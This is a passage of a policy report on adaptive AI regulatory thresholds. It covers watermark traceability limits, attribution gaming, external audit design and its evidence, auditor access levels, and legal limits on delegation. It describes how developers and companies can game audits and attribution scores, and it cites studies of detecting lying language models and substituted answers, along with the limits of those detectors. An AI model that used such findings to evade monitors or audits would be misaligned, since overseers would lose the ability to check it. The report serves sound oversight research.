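| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |

These are the government's own figures, and they don't show how much efficiency would have improved without the programme. The refrigerator figure is also doubtful. Japan changed its test in 2006 because refrigerators were using far more electricity in homes than their labels stated.

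A manufacturer that held back an excellent product to keep the next target low would lose sales to its competitors, and one of them might set the target instead. Officials also exclude unusual technologies that other manufacturers couldn't be expected to adopt when they set targets. For example, they excluded hybrids from the 2015 fuel-economy targets for cars.

An AI regulator could use the best detector on the market as its reference in the same way. The commercial pressure would probably be weaker, because an efficient refrigerator saves its buyer money, while buyers gain little from making a picture traceable by strangers.

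### Quotas that follow the regulator's beliefs

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask how to regulate a company that knows more about a new technology than the regulator does. Their main model makes four assumptions:

- Nobody can undo development once it has happened.
- At any given level of confidence, the company wants to develop the technology at least as far as the regulator does.
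- The company learns privately about harms and benefits as it goes, and the regulator doesn't know what it will learn or how quickly.
- The regulator can't make payments depend on whether the technology turns out to be harmful.

They look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, however the company's learning unfolds. That rule charges a fixed fee for taking part and nothing more as development proceeds, and it sets a hard quota at which the company must stop. For AI, the quota could be an amount of training compute.

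The company pays nothing extra below the quota, so it has no reason to ignore bad news or to stop too early. If it becomes worried enough to stop, the more cautious regulator would want that too. The quota is needed when the company is moderately optimistic. Suppose one more step brings a benefit of 10 if the technology is safe, but a loss of 20 to the company and 90 to society if it isn't. The company will go ahead if it thinks the chance of safety is above 67 per cent, whereas society would want at least 90 per cent. If the company puts the chance at 80 per cent, it will go ahead unless the quota stops it.

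An adaptive hard quota loosens if the regulator's own evidence suggests that further development is worth the risk, and tightens if that evidence becomes more worrying. The company's confidence doesn't affect the quota, because the regulator can't distinguish a company that is 95 per cent sure from one that is 80 per cent sure but claims more because it wants to continue.

This is a good argument for giving a regulator its own experts and evidence, but not for tying a limit to a company's tools. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company can't influence how the regulator learns, so it can't keep a limit loose by hiding a detector. The model's quota also moves in both directions, so it doesn't support a rule that only tightens.

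### Tightening when capabilities surge

Mehta's scheme ties safeguards to the pace of AI progress. Its main signal is a Capability Surge Index, which measures how fast the combined risk scores of the largest laboratories have been rising over the past few weeks or quarters. The scheme supplements the index with faster-moving evidence, such as a model crossing a pre-announced danger threshold.

The industry-wide adjustment is only partly automatic. A public coordinator must respond openly to the index but makes the final decision, as bank regulators do with a similar measure of credit growth. Mehta lets the rules relax partly because a system that only tightens is less likely to survive a change of government.

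Under this scheme, publishing a better attribution tool doesn't subject a laboratory to a stricter rule. But the laboratory may have a reason to hide new capabilities, or to rush past a milestone before the safeguards tighten. To counter this, Mehta proposes gradual changes based on past data, strong audit powers and penalties for false reports. An industry-wide index also reduces each laboratory's influence on the rules. If five laboratories have equal scores and one doubles its own, the total rises by only 20 per cent. With so few laboratories, though, each can still see that its own progress will affect the rules.

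### Paying authors by attribution

Some researchers and companies want AI developers to pay authors according to how much their work influenced each output. Under this scheme, a developer would have a direct financial reason to prefer attribution scores that give more credit to free material. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) show in *FU-AUTHOR* that the developer can shift the scores without lying or breaking any rule.

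Researchers trained a small language model on 20 books, treating 15 as owed payment and five as free. An independent attributor had the real data and model. The developer didn't know which attribution method was used and couldn't query it. The developer then trained the model further on the 15 paid books and made it partly forget the free ones. The authors' share of each dollar fell from 72 cents to 26 when the attributor used TRAK, and to 60 when it used another method, LoGra.

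The trick works because these methods give more credit to text the model has learned less well. Yu and colleagues' correction for well-learned words might weaken the trick, but Keating and colleagues did not test this.

The small model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of text in the paid books fell from 68 to 48 per cent, although a second AI model rated the outputs as more recognisably similar to particular books than before. A milder version cut the authors' share to 47 cents under TRAK, with accuracy at 58 per cent. It isn't clear that a company would accept such losses of accuracy in a commercial model.

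Competition between AI companies may not be enough to encourage better tools. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) models the music market and finds that better attribution can benefit both musicians and AI companies, because it makes royalties less risky. When several companies compete in the model, however, a company profits from improving its tool only if the tool becomes the most accurate on the market, so one that is far behind has little reason to try. Zhang and colleagues also tested current attribution methods on music generators and found the methods too noisy for royalties, so fixed fees were better for nearly all the musicians in their audio test. For six of 22 catalogues, scores from EK-FAC, one of the methods, moved in the opposite direction to the true contribution.

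### Reducing the incentive to hide tools

Having outsiders measure the tools prevents a company from reporting a false miss rate, but not from keeping a better detector secret. Keating and colleagues' experiment shows that even an honest outsider can get a distorted result when the company controls the model under test. Outside measurement works best for tools that outsiders can build and run without the company's help, such as detectors that look for a generator's natural fingerprints.

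Public funding for such tools would give companies less reason to hide them. If a university is likely to publish an equally good detector before the review, a company gains little by waiting. Puller likewise suggests public-interest research where a single company would otherwise suppress innovation. But outside researchers can't develop tools for studying a closed model's internal workings unless the company gives them access.

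Basing the limit on the industry average reduces the penalty for each improvement. With five equal companies, one company's better detector would move the limit only a fifth as far. If the cost fell in proportion, from $12 million to $2.4 million, the company in the example would publish before the review. However, companies with poor tools would slow the tightening of the limit for everyone.

Companies could also agree to improve their tools slowly. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. Puller's model suggests that joint research is less dangerous if each company can also do its own, because any member might then improve faster than the group agreed to.

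Rewards for disclosure directly increase what the company gains by publishing early. In the example, a payment of $7.8 million would be just enough to make early publication worthwhile. It would cost taxpayers less to let the company keep its old limit for one more period while its rivals move to the new one. Publishing early would then be worth $9.5 million, compared with $6.5 million for waiting. But if the company expects many more reviews, the extra period only postpones part of the cost.

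The independent body would have to confirm the improvement before the company received any reward. The reward should also depend on the size of the improvement, or companies would split one advance into several small ones and claim a reward for each.

Mehta's scheme also rewards openness. Models with less independent testing need stronger safeguards, and an hour of testing with full access to the model counts five times as much as an hour through the public interface. A laboratory can therefore reduce its burden by giving testers better access. Mehta describes those weights as placeholders that a pilot would have to adjust.

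## What do mandatory, published external audits add?

External audits can give a regulator figures that don't come from the companies it regulates. The reliability of those figures depends mostly on who chooses and pays the auditors. Publishing the audits is a separate decision, and it matters much more for some parts of the four-part design than for others.

### Three jobs for auditors

In the image-generator example, outside experts check whether each company stays within the limit on untraceable outputs. They measure the detector's miss rate, which goes into the formula for the next limit. They also collect evidence for the next review, such as whether failures occur mostly in one kind of picture or whether small companies can afford the tests.

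A compliance check can work without publication. Companies fear tax inspectors even though the inspectors keep most of their findings secret. Publication helps most when a regulator is slow or too close to the industry, because customers and journalists can then react to a bad result themselves.

The detector's miss rate has to be public because it sets the limit for every company. The independent body should publish it with the sample size, the false-positive rate and the list of edits, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and challenge a mistake. Reviewers also need comparable figures from all companies, but they can read much of the supporting material in confidence if they publish the figures behind any change they make.

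An auditor who works for a company should not supply the number that the formula uses to set the next limit. Suppose lenient auditors report that companies leave 3 per cent of outputs untraceable when the real figure is 8 per cent. The formula would then set the next limit at 4.5 per cent, and a company with an honest auditor would fail even though it was no worse than its rivals. Under a static limit of 10 per cent, the same false reports would do little harm.

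Voluntary audits would distort the formula in a similar way. Suppose three of ten companies volunteer and leave 2 per cent of their outputs untraceable, while the other seven leave 9 per cent. The audited average is 2 per cent, but the true average is 6.9 per cent. A legal duty to be audited removes this bias if the regulator enforces it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

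That system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The board recertified audit teams every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

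Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half of them, chosen at random, spent 2009 and 2010 under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
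- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

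The researchers also repeated some readings at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but 56 per cent of the repeats were. About 37 per cent of the reported readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 10 per cent of the repeats. The auditors were apparently choosing numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

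Under the new rules, the gap between reported and actual compliance fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting more truthfully, not simply from better firms replacing worse ones.

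A survey about six months after the last audit visits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a cut of 28 per cent. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The board reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

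The experiment tested the four changes together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. The new rules didn't get more plants to take part. Each year, 26 to 36 per cent of the plants in each group filed no audit report, although some may not have had to.

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015, using software that assigns auditors at random so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice.

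The reports in the experiment went only to the plant and the board, so pollution fell without any publication. The regulator in the neighbouring state of Maharashtra, by contrast, has published ratings online since 2017, giving large plants between one and five stars for their emissions. According to J-PAL, pilot results suggest that a plant with a public rating is more likely to receive a legally actionable notice from the regulator. Publication may therefore work partly by putting pressure on officials.

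### What carries over to AI

Repeat tests would carry over most easily. A second body could generate its own sample of pictures and compare its failure rate with the auditor's. If the true rate is 5 per cent and each body tests 1,000 pictures, honest results will usually differ by less than 1.9 percentage points. With 10,000 pictures each, they will usually differ by less than 0.6 points, so an auditor who reported 4 per cent would probably attract attention. However, both bodies must test the same version of the generator, and AI companies change their products much faster than textile plants change their boilers. Repeating an analysis of a model's internal workings would reveal little about the auditor's honesty, because honest analysts often disagree on how to explain them.

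Central payment is also practical. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay, including an industry levy, a fund run by the regulator, and payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend one, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies, but they want progress by the end of 2026.

A pool would also reduce the risk that comes from auditors depending on a few clients. Financial auditors often treat 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees as the most that one client can safely provide. An AI auditor with five clients of equal size would get 20 per cent from each, and there are not many more frontier developers than that. This dependence matters much less if the fees come from a pool and the client can't dismiss the auditor.

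Random assignment is harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff in total, and many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. A regulator could draw at random from a short list of auditors with the right skills and no conflict of interest, but the list for a biological-weapons test might contain only one or two names.

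Audits also need a penalty for companies that skip them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a fairly thorough frontier audit costs around $1 million or more, and the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million. If an audit there costs that much, a company that skipped its first one would lose no more than a company that complied, apart from the damage to its reputation.

### Audits under New York City's hiring law

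Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires published audits of some software used to choose between job applicants. Employers that use this software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must post a summary online. The summary gives an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If the software selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires employers to publish these ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

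For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Nobody could tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to apply. An employer with a poor result also had a reason not to publish it, since a rejected applicant could use a low ratio in a discrimination case.

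The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about such software in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

An AI law could avoid part of this failure by requiring a public list of the companies it covers, so anyone could see whose report was missing. It would still need a regulator that looks for violations instead of waiting for complaints. Few people complain about a hiring algorithm because few know one rejected them, and people who see an unmarked AI picture are just as unlikely to know that its maker broke a rule.

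### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Each platform chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The fee can't depend on the result, and an auditor can't serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information from the public version.

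The first reports appeared in late 2024. For each duty, the auditor gave an opinion that was positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative opinion made the overall verdict negative. A platform that failed one minor duty could therefore receive the same overall verdict as one that failed most of its duties, and readers had to go through hundreds of pages to tell the two apart.

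Researchers have mainly criticised the standards behind these opinions. The Act requires "reasonable" and "proportionate" measures without quantifying them, so auditors depend heavily on benchmarks that the platforms provide. Daphne Keller, a platform law scholar at Stanford, argued in 2024 that audits would push platforms towards measures that are easy to count and document, even where careful judgement would serve users better.

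Outsiders have been able to do more with the raw data the Act makes public. Platforms must file a record of each moderation decision in a central database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) compared 353 million of these records, from eight large social media platforms, with the platforms' transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of them at X. They could make this comparison only because the platforms had to report in a common format.

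The published audits don't seem to have been essential for enforcement. The European Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out. It fined the company €120 million in December 2025. An audit report could still help a regulator choose its next case, but that is a smaller benefit than one might expect from the Act's yearly audits.

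Auditors who applied a numerical traceability limit could publish both a figure and a verdict. New York City's law produces figures but sets no limit to judge them by, and the EU's audits produce verdicts with few common figures.

### How much access auditors need

Brundage and colleagues divide frontier AI audits into four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
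|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model from outside, some internal documents | Differences between documents and actual practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some model internals, test logs, records of decisions, staff | Secret training runs, skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, and major decisions as they happen | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
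| 4 | Continuous | Everything, including the computing hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote in January 2026, the third looked very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

An auditor can test a limit on untraceable pictures with much less access than this, by opening ordinary customer accounts and generating pictures. Secret accounts are better than official ones, because a company that recognised the auditor could mark the auditor's pictures more carefully. Auditors need inside access to answer other questions, such as whether the company runs a second version of the generator with the marking switched off.

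In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much inside access helps auditors. For each of three kinds of audit, they trained small programs to act as auditors and varied how far each program could see into a model, how many answers it could collect, and how large the program was.

The first was a fairness audit, in which the program estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More answers cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the program was reasonably large, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The share of untraceable outputs is also an average over outputs, so auditors measuring it will probably benefit more from a larger sample than from deeper access to the model.

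The second audit tested whether the program could detect a dishonest company, which sometimes gave it the model's answer to a different question from the one it had asked. Goyal and colleagues scored the program by the chance that it would rate a random substituted answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A program that saw only the model's final yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, no matter how many it collected. Showing it the model's internal calculations raised the score by about 0.19 on average.

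The third audit looked for lies by four language models of 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The program scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no access to the model's internals. It scored 0.92 with 100 conversations and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. Access to the remaining layers added almost nothing on average, which suggests that a company could sometimes satisfy an auditor by giving fairly limited access.

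These lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from their training data. For some kinds of lie, more access or more data made them worse. A regulator could use them to find suspicious cases but could not reasonably treat a clean result as proof of honesty.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. This also gives regulators room to negotiate. If a company refuses to open its model for a fairness audit, the regulator can ask for many more test queries instead, but more queries would be a poor substitute in audits for manipulation.

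### How often to audit

A yearly audit is too slow for anything that changes with each model. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, or about three a year. Their paper is about internal audits, but its comparison of how quickly findings go out of date applies to external audits too. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new ways to get round its safeguards. Findings about access controls and monitoring last longer, and those about how a company makes decisions last longest.

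Gomez and colleagues compare audits done once a year, two or four times a year, ad hoc, and continuously. More frequent audits keep the findings current but take more of development and safety teams' time. Brundage and colleagues would therefore use several frequencies at once. Auditors would examine a company's management once or twice a year and its models after each major release or serious incident, while software checked the public product continuously. Each finding would list the conditions it depended on and lapse automatically when any of them changed.

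For a traceability limit, software could sample every generator each week at little cost. A full yearly audit could then focus on whether the company had treated the sampling requests like any other customer's.

Companies should not know in advance when auditors will take samples. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that overstates its results by five percentage points in each of 12 reports. When the auditor checked only the sixth report, five false reports went unchecked before the problem was found. Checking every third report reduced that number to two, and checking four reports at random reduced it to 1.3 on average.

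Random checks have only a small advantage over regular ones here, and it depends on the starting date, because regular checks that began with the first report would have caught the company immediately. Keeping the dates secret made a much bigger difference. The auditor never caught the company under any schedule if the company knew the dates and reported honestly on them. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random dates private, the auditor caught the company in every run, even if the company tried to guess them.

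### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The leading companies began to give outsiders much deeper access in the second half of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. The independent evaluator METR investigated the break-in at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

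In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | Access | Who publishes | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, August | Three people for six days, seven agreed questions | METR | Redact any non-public information |
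| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people with employee-like access | METR | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November | Work within an agreed scope | Each assessor | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

These arrangements could reveal things that no outside test would find, such as how a company uses a model before its release. But they are voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner or end the inspection. An assessor who hopes to keep such unusual access has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks for a favourable report.

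Long contact can also make assessors sympathetic to the people they work beside. Rotation helps, but Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports while plants still chose and paid their auditors. Repeat tests by a body with no staff inside the company would be a better check on an embedded assessor's published figures.

A company's control over redactions matters less if an independent reviewer can see what it removed. METR, for example, read the full version of an Anthropic safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. An AI law could require such a statement with every redacted audit report, and could forbid companies from redacting the figures that the threshold depends on.

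### What to publish and what to keep back

Companies object to publication because it can expose trade secrets, help attackers and spoil the tests. The trade secrets objection is weak for a failure rate, because a competitor who learns that a generator leaves 3 per cent of its pictures untraceable learns almost nothing about how to build one. The objection is much stronger for training methods and model internals, which a thorough audit report may describe in detail.

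Security is a better reason to delay publishing audit details than to withhold them permanently. If auditors discover that a particular sequence of edits removes a watermark, publishing the sequence immediately would let anyone use it. Security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish after a fixed period, and auditors could do the same. They could still publish the failure rate immediately, with a general description of the edits.

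Gaming is the most serious of the three problems for a numerical limit. A company that knew the exact test pictures could make sure its watermark survived in them. The independent body should therefore publish its method and a few examples but keep the rest secret. It also can't release old test sets if it wants to run new detectors on them at later reviews. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies promise not to keep test material or train on it, and that auditors plant distinctive items in the tests so they can later recognise a model that has learned from them.

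Publication also gives companies more to lose from an accurate bad report. In Gujarat, a plant bought a false report to avoid a penalty from the board. If the report had also been public, the plant would have worried about its customers and neighbours too, and would probably have paid more for a false report. A law that made audits public but let companies choose and pay their auditors could therefore make the reports less accurate.

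Brundage and colleagues propose a full report for the board and a shorter one for the public, with some safeguards. The public summary would follow a standard format and cover the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions, and the auditor would state that it is fair. The company could correct factual mistakes before publication, and the auditor would record any remaining objections.

To support automatic tightening, the summary would also need to include the measured rate, the sample size, the version tested and the date. If the limit is 6 per cent, companies at 5.9 and 1 per cent both comply, so verdicts alone would not show whether the industry was struggling to meet the limit or was already well below it.

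| What the public sees | Can outsiders check the formula? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Yes | Exposes trade secrets and methods of attack |
| Summary with a verdict only | No | Hides how close each company is to the limit |
| Summary with measured figures, full report to the regulator | Yes | Outsiders can't check how the auditor got the figures |

The last option fits the four-part design best, and a further tier of access would reduce its weakness. The Digital Services Act already lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from large platforms. An AI regulator could likewise let approved researchers read full audit reports on its premises and repeat some of the tests.

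The law would also have to limit how long publication can be delayed. If a company could postpone a report until after a review, reviewers could not use its evidence until the next review two years later. A 90-day deadline would leave time to fix most security flaws, and the measured figures could be published immediately.

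## When is a static rule the better choice?

A static rule is the better choice when the right threshold changes slowly, or when changing the threshold would do more harm than leaving it wrong. It can also be safer if companies are likely to dominate every review. Constitutional law also limits the alternatives, because a legislature can't leave every decision about a threshold to a regulator, an auditor or a formula.

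### The case for leaving the number alone

Companies can plan around a fixed limit. A developer that designs an image generator under a limit of 10 per cent knows the same limit will apply at release. The developer also keeps the full benefit of any better detector it builds, since its success can't make the limit stricter. Under a rule that tightens, a published formula and a notice period restore part of this certainty. The developer still can't predict how good detectors will be in four years, but the statute can restrict how far the limit may fall. If it can fall by at most a third at each review, a limit of 10 per cent can't go below 6.7 per cent after the first review or 4.4 per cent after the second.

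That restriction should apply only to tightening. Suppose the limit is two percentage points above the detector's miss rate, and the miss rate rises from 4 to 8 per cent. The limit should then rise from 6 to 10 per cent. If it could rise by only a third, it would reach only 8 per cent, and a company that marked every picture would fail about half its audits by chance.

Courts can apply a static rule easily. With a changing limit, a judge first has to establish which version applied on the day of the alleged breach, but this is a small problem if the regulator publishes dated versions. US law adjusts the limit on individual contributions to federal candidates for inflation every two years, and it rose from $3,300 to $3,500 per election for 2025–26. Disputes about the measurement used to set a limit would be harder to resolve. AI companies can influence a detector's miss rate in a way that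 campaign donors can't influence inflation, and a company facing a fine would have a strong reason to challenge the test. The Clean Air Act gives opponents of a new national rule 60 days to challenge it in court, and an AI statute could set a similar deadline.

Small companies find changes harder to afford. If adapting to a new limit costs $200,000, that is 4 per cent of a year's revenue for a company earning $5 million and 0.002 per cent for one earning $10 billion. A public body could supply the reference detector for free, and small companies could have longer to prepare. But a static compute threshold can be worse for small developers, because it covers more of them as training budgets grow.

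The democratic argument for a static rule is that voters know whom to blame for a number that elected legislators chose. But with an adjustable threshold, legislators can still choose the formula, the long-term goal and the permitted range, and keep a right to object to each change, as the European Parliament and the Council do for the AI Act's compute threshold. Accountability for a static number also weakens with time. Most of the members of Congress who set the US limits on radio ownership in 1996 have since left.

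### Deciding in advance or afterwards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of writing laws as rules and as standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles what the law requires before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a court or regulator to settle it afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people have to predict what they will mean and courts have to work out the answer in each case. People are also more likely to behave as the law intends if they can find out cheaply what a rule requires.

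A rule is therefore worth creating if people will use it often enough. Let F be the extra cost of creating the rule and s the saving each time somebody applies it instead of a standard. The rule pays for itself after

F/s uses

With invented figures of $4 million for F and $50,000 for s, that is 80 uses.

If 200 companies each test their generators four times a year, a limit on untraceable pictures would reach that number, and so be worth setting, in about five weeks. A threshold for how much help a model may give to someone making a biological weapon might apply to only five models a year, so it would take 16 years. A regulator would do better to judge those models one at a time, and would have to do so before their release, because a court's decision after an attack would come too late.

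Reviews raise the cost of a rule. Suppose working out a threshold from scratch costs $4 million, and people use the threshold 20 times a year. A static rule takes four years to reach the 80 uses that recover this cost, and it saves money from then on. If the regulator instead works out the threshold from scratch every two years, people use each version only 40 times and the rule never pays for itself. If a formula cuts the cost of an update to $500,000, the savings from ten uses cover it.

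Developers use a compute threshold more often than it may seem, because those that check the number and find they are exempt have used the rule too. Many of these exempt developers are small and would find a vague standard especially expensive to interpret.

### Starting with principles

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments begin with broad principles for frontier AI, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and become more specific as good practice emerges. Their principles are much like Kaplow's standards. The wording of a principle can stay the same for years while what it requires in practice changes, so legislators don't have to update it as often as a numerical threshold. Precise rules also encourage companies to meet the letter of the law while ignoring its purpose, which Schuett and colleagues illustrate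 with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

But principles give companies less certainty than rules, and regulators find them harder to enforce. Schuett and colleagues therefore want close supervision by regulators and independent third parties, and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. They say they are assuming, among other things, that many safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They think a more rule-based approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

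The first assumption fits explanations of a model's internal workings better than image watermarks, which a regulator could already test. The assumption about legal uncertainty concerns frontier developers, but a small company making an image generator may not have the lawyers to deal with that uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues also describe a middle option, in which standards bodies specify a result and let the company choose the method. Their example is a certain level of robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A limit on untraceable outputs is this kind of rule.

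Regulation can become less specific with experience. US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s. The requirements had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island, and people considered them too burdensome. An AI law should therefore let the regulator change or abandon a threshold that isn't working.

### What a US legislature may delegate

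Congress can give an agency discretion if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", which means a clear general policy and clear boundaries. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for lacking one, both in 1935.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a contribution rate that changes by formula. Telecommunications companies pay a percentage of their revenue into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries. The FCC sets the percentage every quarter by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue. In early 2022 it was 25.2 per cent. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a maximum. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, and pointed out that a statute could contain a numerical limit and still leave an agency with boundless power. It also allowed Congress to define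 the subsidised services as an "evolving level" that the FCC resets as technology advances.

Congress could therefore almost certainly enact a formula, with a stated goal, for limiting untraceable outputs. Restrictions on how far the limit may move would reassure companies, but the Constitution doesn't seem to require them. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the majority but warned that delegating power to agencies independent of the president raises further substantial questions. An independent regulator could thus face a challenge that an ordinary department would avoid.

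Private bodies are subject to a stricter test. A private non-profit company prepares the estimates for the telecommunications fund. The Court accepted this because the estimates have no effect until the FCC approves them, even if it nearly always approves them. A private laboratory could likewise measure a detector's miss rate if an agency approved the resulting limit. Letting the formula set the limit whenever the regulator missed its deadline would be riskier, because a private laboratory's figure would then become law without any official deciding that it should. If the statute includes that default, a government institute should do the measuring.

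Auditors with enforcement powers could also face a legal challenge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), appeals courts disagree about the enforcement powers of a private authority that polices US horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit objected that the authority could investigate, impose fines and sue without the FTC's approval. The Sixth Circuit thought it was enough that officials could review the penalties, at least in a challenge to the whole act. Petitions in both cases were pending at the Supreme Court in September 2026. The same dispute would arise over AI auditors who could fine companies, but not over those who only report measurements.

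Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to exercise powers of vast economic and political significance. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that the doctrine helps explain why the Supreme Court has lost interest in stricter limits on delegation. But *What Makes a Question “Major”?* (Lim, 2026) describes how the justices disagreed about the doctrine when they ruled in 2026 that an emergency-powers act did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) considers the doctrine more tenuous since that ruling. A new AI statute can avoid the problem by explicitly granting the power to change a threshold. An agency that claimed that power under an older law would take a much bigger risk.

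The compute thresholds of California, New York and Illinois are in state law, so what their legislatures may delegate depends on state constitutions rather than on the rules for Congress. Some state courts enforce limits on delegation more strictly than federal courts do.

### Essential elements in EU law

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (quoted in a cep commentary) lets EU legislators authorise the Commission to supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of a law. The legislators must decide the essential elements themselves.

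The European Court of Justice's *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012) applied the same distinction under an earlier procedure. The EU's border code allowed additional measures on surveillance, and the Council used this power to let border guards stop, search and seize ships. The Court annulled the decision because such powers required a political choice between conflicting interests and could interfere with people's fundamental rights, so only the legislature could grant them. It also held that what counts as essential must rest on objective grounds that judges can review, so legislators can't settle the question by calling something a detail. Parliament could still sue even though it had not opposed the measure when it had the chance.

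By this test, the Commission could probably raise the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, since the Act sets the number and authorises the Commission to amend it. It probably couldn't use that power to cap the computing power that companies use for research, because legislators have never weighed the interests involved. A limit on untraceable outputs is a less clear case. It would make the existing duty to mark AI content more precise, but if it were strict enough to drive some generators off the market, a court might consider it a political choice.

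Legislators can reduce this risk by putting the formula and the goal in the law, so that the limit follows from their own decision. They would still have to restrict the regulator's choice of test, because adding one very harsh edit to the test could change the measured miss rate, and therefore the limit, more than years of technical progress would.

### Lobbying at reviews

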